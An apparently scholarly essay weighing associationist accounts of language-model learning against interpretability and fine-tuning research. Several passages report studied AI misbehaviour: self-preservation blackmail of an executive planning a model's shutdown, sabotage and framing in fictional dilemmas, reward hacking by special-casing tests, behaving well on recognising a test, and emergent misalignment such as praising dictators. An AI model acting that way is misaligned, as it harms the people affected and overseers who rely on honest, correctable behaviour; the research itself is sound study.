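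The reply is more informative if it also specifies how the elements combine. If a model combines them according to how often it has encountered similar combinations, it should do badly when the right answer differs from the familiar one, as many models did when they recommended walking to a car wash. It should also treat the Exponential Time Hypothesis as true, since most of the relevant literature assumed it. The refutation is evidence against this version of the reply, at least as a complete account.

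A better version of this explanation adds selection. A model can try many arguments, and a proof checker or the model's own checks can reject those that fail. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and only one of ten options works at each step. Random choices would succeed about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, while a model that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step would succeed about once in 38,000. Selection can then find the proof, but only because the model already makes good choices in an argument that nobody has written before.

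The behaviourist can say that training rewarded similar choices in other proofs but, as with Chomsky's painting, someone then has to say in advance which similarities matter. One could propose that a model can combine only those proof techniques that have appeared together in its training text. A proof that depended on two techniques nobody had combined before would refute this proposal, and developers could search the text to check. A behaviourist who allowed the model to combine any techniques a problem requires would avoid that risk of refutation, but would then need to explain how the model recognises what the problem requires.

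## Internal states between cue and response

A model that picks a proof technique to suit a problem must have some internal process that leads from the text of the problem to the choice. Radical behaviourists think an explanation can leave this process out, because they count it as more behaviour that the prompt and the training history explain. Psychologists could argue about this for decades because they had few ways to change one internal state of an animal without changing the others.

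Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that researchers can record and alter anything inside a neural network, within the limits of their computing power. Geiger and his colleagues hold that explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it. By this standard, an internal state helps explain a model's answer if changing the state changes the answer while the prompt and the weights stay the same.

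### Information and use

Millière and Buckner give two conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must reliably carry information about it, and the system must use that information. A state can carry information that nothing uses. For example, the heat of a computer's processor shows how hard a program is working, but the program may never use that information.

Researchers test whether a network's internal activity carries a piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier, on that activity. For example, a model needs the subject's grammatical number to choose the right verb form. To test for this information, researchers run many sentences through the network, record its activity at one layer and train the probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activity carries information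 about number.

A probe can easily decode a property from a network's activity, because a network that has just read a sentence still contains most of the information in it. A flexible enough probe can even learn to compute a property that the network never computes. To test whether the network uses the property, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens to the output.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did both with BERT, an older language model that fills in a missing word from the text on either side. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", it should give "goes" a higher probability than "go". Using probes, they could recover number almost perfectly from nouns and visible verbs at every layer. At the gap, information about number was absent at first and built up over the first seven layers.

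They then erased the information. Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the probe multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results. The total is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which the probe classifies as singular. The method multiplies the probe's weights by this total, giving 1.2 and 1.6, and subtracts them from the activity. That leaves 0.8 and −0.6, for which the probe's total is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same procedure gives a total of zero for any sentence, because the squares of the two weights add up to 1. The researchers then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until no probe of this kind could detect grammatical number.

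Erasing information about grammatical number made BERT worse at choosing verbs, so it had been using that information. Erasing it at the noun reduced accuracy only up to the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, and erasing it at the gap did so only after the ninth, which suggests that the information had moved from the noun to the gap by then. Most of it reached the gap through other words. Stopping the gap from drawing directly on the noun lowered accuracy by about 10%, while stopping every word from doing so lowered it by up to 40%.

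One result shows why both tests are necessary. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could detect grammatical number in either, but erasing what it found had little effect at the gap. BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, and the probe had detected information at the gap that the model did not use.

Interventions can also give misleading results. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) searched a small model, Pythia-70M, for patterns of activity that mark number. Removing the plural patterns from a plural subject made the model choose singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it choose plural ones. The singular patterns had less influence, as if the model treats a noun as singular unless something marks it as plural. Two larger models gave similar results.

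However, one pattern that strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers switched it on had a different role in normal operation. In phrases like "the dogs that the woman sees", it matched the number of "woman", although the next verb has to agree with "dogs". Changing a state can therefore change an answer that the state does not ordinarily control, so researchers also have to check that the state takes the right values without intervention.

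Millière and Buckner also expect a representation to be capable of error, and even a state that passes all these tests may not be. If a frog's brain state responds to flies and occasionally to bees, we can call the response to a bee a mistake only if the state is for detecting flies. Many philosophers think a state's history of selection determines what it is for, and for a network that history is its training. A behaviourist could welcome this view, since it makes what a state represents depend partly on learning history.

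### The state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) searched Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, for an unstated middle step, like Peru between "Lima" and "Spanish". Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin".

The researchers first trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. This network represents the model's activity as a combination of patterns from a set of 30 million, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers could then trace which patterns had contributed to "Austin". The Dallas patterns strengthened patterns for Texas, and these combined with patterns for naming a capital to produce the answer.

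The researchers checked the trace by changing the activity of the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas patterns, the Texas patterns weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the patterns for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas patterns with the California patterns from the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

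The answer therefore depended on more than a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". The trace also contained such a link, and the model seems to have used both routes.

Lindsey and colleagues found a different sort of intermediate state when a model wrote poems. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" pattern there changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

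The tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems. The readable network also imitates the model imperfectly and does not explain why attention goes where it does. The examples show that such intermediate states exist and can affect the response, but not how often a model depends on them.

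### One state for many questions

Anthropic researchers tested newer models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in the vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They could then swap the patterns for two words while the model was answering.

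Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The pattern for "spider" appears partway through the network, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

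The pattern for "ant" might have worked only because it contained some of the pattern for "six". To check, the researchers also swapped the patterns for the answers. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, so the model was using the middle step before it had the answer.

A model can use the same internal state to answer several questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" in that state changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This was one of the better cases. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange produced the right new answer 76 times, and doubling its strength raised that to 101.

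Other uses of the same information were unaffected. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
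| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The model must have had information about the language in all five tasks, but it used the swapped pattern only when it had to name the language or work something out from it. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the most active of these word patterns left the model fluent and about as good as before at classifying sentiment and finding facts in a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

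The unaffected tasks could involve internal states even if they are habits. A behaviourist might call them habits because a model has practised continuing text more than anything else, and that may be right. BERT's choice of verb is also a routine task, yet it depends on a state that researchers can find and erase.

### Whether internal structure rules out association

An associationist can accept all of these results. "Dallas" may call up Texas, and Texas together with "capital" may call up Austin, a chain of two associations of the kind Hume described. The exchanges are evidence against the cruder view that a model contains only direct links from texts to next tokens. We still need to know whether the steps themselves are associative, and so tied to their particular content.

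Addition shows how hard this can be to decide. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku follows two paths at once when it adds 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it did this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which does not match the computation the researchers traced.

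The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like an entry in a memorised table, so it is about as associative as internal processing can be. But the model uses this entry in very different contexts. It was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was predicting the year of publication, 1995. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A link between digits can explain the 5, but not how the model recognised that the citation required addition, or which numbers to add.

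Millière and Buckner describe a similar mixture in Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read the positions of the pieces from the network's activity. When they flipped a piece in this internal board, the network chose moves that were legal in the altered position. The internal board therefore meets the conditions of information and use. But later work suggested that the network tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that sometimes conflict. Finding a representation does not refute association if many content-specific links produce that representation.

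Some networks do learn steps that are independent of content. In another experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, a network trained only on short programs learned to trace a variable's value through them, whatever the names and values were. It used shallow shortcuts at first and developed the general method later in training. Language models trained on ordinary text also appear to form a general circuit for syllogisms, but world knowledge can override it when the logical conclusion is false. This would explain why a model can follow an argument in one case and give the familiar answer in another.

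### The covert-behaviour reply

Radical behaviourists can describe the unstated "spider" as covert behaviour. On this view, it is a response to the words about webs and a cue for "eight", and training shaped it by the same laws as the model's visible answers. The description fits surprisingly well, since researchers found these internal patterns by looking for words that the model was disposed to output. Some behaviourists add that tracing the internal mechanism has little point, because many different structures could have learned the same behaviour from the same training history.

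The exchanges test this reply. When "ant" replaces "spider" inside the model, the answer changes from 8 to 6, although the prompt and the training history stay the same. An explanation based only on the prompt and the history predicts the same answer both times, so it must be wrong about one of them.

The behaviourist can fix this by including the covert response in the explanation. Ants are associated with six legs in the training text, so a covert "ant" should lead to "six". The behaviourist can therefore use past learning to predict the effect of an intervention that never occurred in training. But the prediction works only because the behaviourist now refers to a state between the prompt and the answer, and identifies it by looking inside the model.

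It is harder to predict when an exchange will fail. After the exchange, the words about webs still favour "eight" while the altered state favours "six". These cues would rarely, if ever, have conflicted in ordinary text, so the training history is not enough to predict which will prevail. Measurements of the model's internal activity did help, because exchanges tended to fail when the original concept had been only weakly present in that activity, as it often was for number words.

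An intervention gives weaker evidence the further it pushes a network from its normal activity. Geiger and colleagues distinguish interventions that set a state to a value some other real input would produce from those that set it to a value no real input would produce. Inserting California patterns taken from a question about Oakland stays close to the normal range. But to make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to insert the synonym patterns at six times their natural strength. Neither the training history nor a theory of what a state represents is much help in predicting how a network should respond to activity it never normally has.

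A behaviourist can still accept internal states, as Solinsky and Pakhomov do. They treat the prompt as the stimulus, the tokens as the response and the patterns in between as intermediaries, whose meaning comes only from their causes and effects. This gives up the claim that history and environment are enough to explain behaviour. It is still disputed whether it helps to say what a state stands for, as in the imagined case of the shop's closing time. Saying that a state stands for China lets us predict the new capital, language and continent all at once, but the many failed exchanges suggest that this description is only partly right.

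### Tests from outside

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as they study animals and people, by observing what the agents do and changing their surroundings. They are not trying to revive behaviourism. One lesson they take from its history is that looking only at inputs and outputs limits what we can understand.

Cherep and colleagues are mainly concerned that equal scores can hide different strategies. Suppose one agent repairs the cause of a software bug, while another writes special cases for the inputs that failed, and both versions pass every test. Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test as a further measurement of the agents' actions that must differ whenever the property of interest differs, even if the scores are equal. Here, the researcher could examine the agents' code changes or test both versions on inputs that neither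 agent has seen.

Two structures that behave alike in training may behave differently in a new situation, so anyone who wants to predict the difference has a reason to care which one the model has. This is also a reply to behaviourists who think internal structure is unimportant because many structures could have learned the same behaviour.

Cherep and colleagues see work on internal mechanisms as a complement to studying behaviour, but consider it hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across many settings. A trace can show how a model reached "Austin" from one prompt. Researchers have to test the model in the relevant conditions to learn how reliably it answers such questions, or how it behaves on a website designed to influence it. In an earlier experiment, Cherep and colleagues altered features such as prices and ratings on shopping pages and found that AI agents were far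 more sensitive to them than human shoppers were. The comparison has to use behaviour because nobody can trace the same processes in the shoppers.

A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and tests that look only at behaviour can miss this. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail, and its behaviour alone gave the researchers no particular reason to doubt that result. But internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it threatened blackmail some of the time. The suppression might have disturbed the model in other ways, so researchers need to compare this result with the effect of suppressing unrelated patterns to the same extent.

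## What fine-tuning teaches beyond the trained response

If the simplest associative account is right, fine-tuning strengthens the responses in its examples and changes little else, so two models trained on the same answers should behave the same way. Researchers can test this without looking inside a model by keeping the answers the same and changing the text around them in the training examples.

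### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions or the values they meant it to have.

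*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how far the behaviour had spread.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code. The other contained nearly the same insecure code as the original dataset, but the user asked for it as material for a security class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither control produced the broad effect. Practice in writing insecure code therefore cannot by itself explain the answers about dictators.

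The basic effect is easy to reproduce. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment scores fell in four model families, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, after training on insecure code. The size of the effect is less certain, because another language model judges the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially with the choice of judge or cut-off score, and may include answers that are bad only because the model has become less capable.

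The classroom control does not always work either. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the classroom version. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found may therefore depend on the model.

### Inoculation prompting

An associationist can reply that the request for classroom material is itself a cue, and that cues compete. A harmless experiment shows this competition more clearly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics problems, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered other requests in Spanish and capitals too.

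They repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and left it out of the test. This time the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. They call such a sentence an inoculation prompt because it exposes the model to a trait during training and so protects it from acquiring the trait in general.

The same experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave these results when the test prompt told the model to be helpful and concise:

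| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in Spanish, ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The figures in the first row are low because that model learned both habits and combined them. No training example had English in capitals or Spanish in ordinary letters, so the instruction separated two habits that had always occurred together. The separation was less complete when the test prompt left out the request to be concise. The model trained with the Spanish instruction then wrote English in capitals only 35% of the time.

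Inoculation also works on behaviour that developers worry about. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code, the trained models still wrote insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that cheated by returning whatever value the visible test expected. They tried four wordings of an instruction to write code that passes only that test. Training with two of these wordings left the model better at solving problems properly than before, although every example was a cheat.

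### Blocking by an instruction

Blocking offers a simple explanation. The instruction already predicts Spanish, as the light predicted the shock for Kamin's rats, so the Spanish answers produce little error and the model learns little association between the rest of the prompt and Spanish.

Suppose a model has a 0.01 probability of answering a mathematics problem in Spanish, and an instruction to use Spanish raises this to 0.98. Every training answer is in Spanish and in capitals. The error for Spanish is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.02 with it, so the instruction makes the first correction towards Spanish about fifty times smaller. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the error for capitals stays near 0.99 and the model learns them as quickly as it would without the instruction.

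Wichers and colleagues put this into a formula for a trait's level in ordinary use, after the developers have removed the instruction:

change in trait = carry-over × (level in the training answers − level the instruction already produces)

The carry-over is the share of the change that remains when the instruction is removed. Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for playfulness, the model starts at 20, and the carry-over is 1. Ordinary training raises the model's score by 70 points. If an instruction to be playful already brings the model to 80, training under that instruction adds only 10 points.

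The term in brackets is a prediction error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and it can be negative. Training with an instruction that brings the model's playfulness to 95 should therefore leave the model slightly less playful than before once the instruction is removed. Wichers and colleagues saw one such case. They also estimated the carry-over for eight traits under four combinations of instructions and training answers, and the estimates were consistently close to 1.

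The formula also explains a failure. When the training answers were both empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful stopped the model from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction already predicted some of the empathy. An instruction to be brief did not interfere with learning playfulness, since brief answers are not especially playful.

If blocking is the right explanation, the instructions that best bring out a trait before training should also protect best against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two effects in four settings. But several of their instructions protected the Qwen2 base model even though none had made it cheat before training. With another model, a worked example of cheating also protected well despite producing no cheating beforehand.

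Counting how often a model cheats may miss part of what an instruction predicts. Suppose a cheating answer has ten tokens and the instruction raises the probability of each from 0.25 to 0.5. The probability of the whole answer rises from about one in a million to one in a thousand, so a researcher who samples a few hundred answers will probably see no cheating either way, even though the error on each token has fallen by a third. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) defines a more direct measure, which is how much the instruction raises the log probability of the actual training answer. If an instruction protected a model without raising that number, blocking could not be the explanation.

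### Why the instruction predicts the answer

Blocking explains why a good prediction prevents learning, but not how "You always speak in Spanish" comes to predict Spanish. The model might interpret the sentence as an instruction, or it might just associate the word "Spanish" with Spanish text.

The control prompts show that adding just any sentence is not enough. For example, "Answer in English" did little to stop a model from learning to agree with users who were wrong. Tan and colleagues also compared two closely matched prompts for the insecure code. Both said that the model writes code for users and is helpful, honest and harmless outside of code. The one that prevented emergent misalignment added that the model's code often has a subtle error, while the one that failed to prevent it added only that users often ask for code.

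Wichers and colleagues came even closer to changing only one word between instructions. They trained a model on restaurant reviews in which those that mentioned ambience always had high ratings. An instruction saying that reviews in the ambience category are more favourable reduced the model's reliance on this pattern. The same instruction naming food or shoe size instead worked much less well. In their experiment on agreeing with users, instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement, whereas most instructions that treated the user's answer as correct did reduce agreement.

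The content of an instruction therefore matters, at least in that it must mention the right behaviour. These comparisons do not show that the model uses the meaning of the whole sentence, because each effective prompt also contains words that the ineffective one lacks. Testing "You never speak in Spanish" would be more informative, because the prompt keeps the word "Spanish" but should lead to the opposite answer if the model uses the whole sentence's meaning.

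An ordinary association between a prompt and a response can be enough to keep the effects of fine-tuning from spreading to other prompts. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then trained it only on German answers. When these answers followed "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to answer in German as Bob too, but when they followed "You are Alice", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage of training, the Alice prompt did not stop the German from spreading.

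This is very close to Kamin's design, with "You are Alice" in place of the light. The name "Alice" does not itself suggest German, so the protection must have come from the earlier training. The model may have stored a link from the name to German, or something more like the belief that Alice speaks German, and the answers are consistent with either. A version that linked Alice with capital letters worked less well, and the researchers could not identify why.

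One result is hard to explain by blocking. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also produced some emergent misalignment, which the instruction about a malicious, evil assistant reduced. Blocking can explain the reduction only if the instruction made such tastes easier to predict, which is possible but far from obvious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats odd tastes as a sign of bad intent, which the instruction explains. They could test the simpler blocking account by measuring how probable the answers were under the instruction before training.

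### What stays tied to the prompt

If an instruction predicted the training answers perfectly, the model would learn nothing about the trait. In practice it learns something, and a suitable prompt can bring it out. Tan and colleagues gave the prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to models trained on the classroom version of the insecure code, and the models gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model, so the fine-tuned models were not just following an instruction.

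Blocking alone cannot account for this. The models had learned the broad tendency but showed it mainly in the training setting, much as Skinner's pigeon stretched its neck only when the light was on. The classroom request had limited where the behaviour appeared but had not fully prevented the models from learning it.

Another question is how a model recognises that setting. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in its inoculation prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts containing the word brought back misaligned behaviour, and prompts that negated the original instruction often did so as well. A model that understood the negation should have done the opposite, so this is good evidence for an associative link. But English synonyms of the invented word often had the same effect, which a link to the exact token would not explain. The behaviour seems instead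 to have become attached to a concept, largely regardless of the meaning of the sentence it appeared in. The strength of these effects varied widely between training runs.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

Prediction error can also explain why training on one subject should affect others. Suppose 100 examples each have one feature of their own and one that they all share. Every correction changes both features equally, so after equal practice on all the examples, the shared feature has gained 100 times as much strength as any specific one. If the two together must reach a strength of 1, the shared feature ends at about 0.99 and each specific one at about 0.01. Rescorla's rats learned to fear the room for a similar reason.

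Any future prompt that activates the shared feature will then bring out the trained tendency. But every example would also share a feature for insecure code, and that feature need not affect answers about dictators. The arithmetic explains why training favours shared features, but not why one of them is so broad.

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization* (2025), raises the same puzzle, but the resulting behaviour isn't malicious. They fine-tuned a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds. It then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in that century, for instance by naming the telegraph as an important recent invention. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes 81 questions that test for this behaviour, such as what year it is and where a seriously ill person should go.

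Training must have changed something that is active even when nobody mentions birds, such as a feature for text from the period when the old bird names were used. An association between those names and telegraphs is plausible, since both occur in the same old books, but a question about the current year contains no bird name to cue it. Strengthening the period feature would make all the old names more probable at once and, as a side effect, make mentions of telegraphs more probable too.

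A model might also treat the training examples as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that the author of some code is malicious, and a malicious author is 20 times as likely as an honest one to include a flaw without mentioning it. One example of an unmentioned flaw raises the chance to 17%, and a second raises it to 80%. If the user has asked for flawed code, both kinds of author would supply it, so the chance stays at 1%. This explains the classroom control. It also explains inoculation, because the examples add less evidence when a sentence already describes the assistant as malicious.

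The two explanations make similar predictions, since gradient descent could carry out the inference by adjusting a shared feature that represents a malicious author. Nadaf looked for such a feature in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after a description of a dangerously reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. Because the answer was identical, any difference in internal activity over its words had to come from the description.

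Nadaf found largely the same differences in four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code. Removing these patterns throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random patterns had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The model therefore had a broad feature for the kind of speaker before the harmful training, and this feature was enough to produce the behaviour. The removal result is less conclusive, because removing the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training examples.

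Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over the four subjects made the model more misaligned than the sum of the separate effects could explain. This fits the idea that the subjects share a feature, since splitting the data gives each subject-specific feature a quarter of the training but gives the shared feature as much as before.

Evidence that the model responds to intent is weaker. Nadaf measured how the first training update would change the model's preference for misaligned answers. Insecure code increased this preference more than the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. By one measure, a first update on ordinary friendly conversation increased the preference more than insecure code did. Much of the first update's effect therefore has no obvious connection with intent.

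### Ethical advice

If training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour more widely, training on a narrow set of good ones might too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across the three types of dilemma.

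Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant always behaved well, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. The action was correct in both sets, so the difference came from the discussion of reasons.

In another training set, users described their own ethical problems and the assistant gave them careful advice, but the assistant faced no dilemmas itself. Training on three million tokens of this advice produced the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, on which training with the test-like examples had made little difference.

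The result counts against the view that fine-tuning strengthens only the practised response in situations like the practised one, because advising a user and deciding not to blackmail an engineer are different acts in different settings. The details of the advice also mattered. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step the misalignment rate was 19%.

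Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone. An associationist could answer that the better responses contain more ethical language, and that training linked this language to difficult choices in general. Researchers could test this by keeping the reasons but attaching each to the wrong dilemma. The training data would contain as much about honesty and harm as before, but the reasons would no longer support the decisions. If the benefit remained, it would not require understanding the reasons.

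Training on texts about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well also reduced the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%. These texts do not show an assistant answering a user, so the improvement did not come from practising such answers. The reward-seeking experiments with o3 likewise changed a model's behaviour by training it on documents alone.

Other findings in the same study look more like cue-dependence. In a version of one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was named Claude than when it had another name. The model's earlier safety training was almost entirely conversation, without the software tools available in the dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools that were no help with the requests to some of this training. Misbehaviour in the dilemmas then fell substantially, although a principle about blackmail should not depend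 on whether a list of tools is present.

### Preferences in lists of numbers

Fine-tuning can change a model's preferences even when the training text has no relevant content for the model to interpret. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often. The effect depended on both models having the same starting point, for example as copies of one model.

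When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and about 30,000 lists, the share of answers naming owls rose from about 10% to 25%. No one could learn about owls from the lists, so the student model cannot have acquired the preference by understanding their content.

Shared weights can explain how this is possible. Suppose a model's output on a number task is the sum of two weights, and its liking for owls depends only on the second. A teacher that began as a copy of the student has a second weight 1 higher, so its output on the number task is also 1 higher. Training the student to match that output raises each of its weights by 0.5, so its liking for owls also rises by 0.5. A student with different starting weights might use the second weight for something else. If the teacher likes owls only because of an instruction, its activity differs from the student's while its weights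 are the same, but the same kind of overlap could pass on the preference.

The student linked numbers with owls as a side effect of using the same weights for both. This learning did not require the student to interpret anything, but it was not an association in the usual sense, because the student's training never paired the two.

An inoculation experiment by Tan and colleagues also suggests that the meaning of a sentence matters little here. They added various instructions to the number lists during training. Telling the model that it loved owls kept it from acquiring a preference for owls, as blocking predicts. Telling it that it hated owls also worked, but telling it that it loved birds did not. If the effect depended on attitudes, the instruction about loving birds should have worked better than the one about hating owls. Mentioning owls at all seems to have made the teacher's numbers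 easier to predict.

The effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in open models with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A preference passed to the student only when the added set was neither too small nor too large, and training all the weights removed the effect. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes its models for customers, so LoRA may not explain the results for GPT-4.1.

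Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depended on the prompt, which makes this one of the results in language models that most resemble a conditioned response to a particular cue. They trained one student on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, under a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". When asked for its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, but 0.9% of the time under a prompt that called it Qwen. In students trained under the Qwen prompt, activating the added weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for the animals they tested.

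### Predicting how far training will reach

Training on ethical advice carried over successfully, but alignment training often generalises poorly, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team. He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team works on the same models as Kutasov and colleagues, and its judgement covers far more training than their most successful experiments.

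OpenAI had less success with documents as well. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested further training on texts that portray AI systems as misaligned. The model behaved worse in situations close to those texts, but the effect tended to disappear after OpenAI trained it to reason. The effect also did not carry over to more realistic tests of conversation and agentic work, where training on texts about well-behaved AI systems produced similar scores. In the Anthropic experiments, by contrast, improvements from training on documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The experiments used different texts and different models, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

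A theory of learning should predict when what is learned will generalise. Associationists expect a response to generalise to similar cues, and they can use a model's internal activity to measure similarity in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activity on test questions before any harmful fine-tuning and could predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

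*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) looked at which prompts bring back a behaviour after inoculation. The most effective prompts put the model into an internal state close to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than shared words or a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The study covered two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. It did not alter the internal states, so they may only accompany whatever brings the behaviour back. Moving a model into the training state while it reads an unrelated prompt would show whether the state itself is the cue.

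## Whether interpretation of meaning must be added

An instruction such as "You never speak in Spanish" could affect a model through the meaning of the whole sentence, or only through the word "Spanish". If models respond to the meaning of whole sentences, explaining their behaviour seems to require an account of how they interpret that meaning. But "meaning" can refer to three things, and an explanation may need only one of them.

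### Three kinds of meaning

A text's sense is what it says, as opposed to its wording. "The shop shuts at six" and "Six is closing time at the shop" have the same sense, while "The shop opens at six" has a different sense even though it shares most of its words with the first sentence. In the weakest use of the term, a model interprets a text if its answers depend on the text's sense and not only on which words have occurred together. Researchers can test this by comparing prompts and answers, without looking inside the model.

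A stronger claim is that a model's internal states have content, meaning that they represent something and can misrepresent it. Millière and Buckner describe a test for misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check the internal state that normally tracks grammatical number. If it has the value for "plural", they change it to the value for "singular". If the model then writes the correct verb, it had probably misrepresented the subject. If the state already had the value for "singular", the mistake came from somewhere else.

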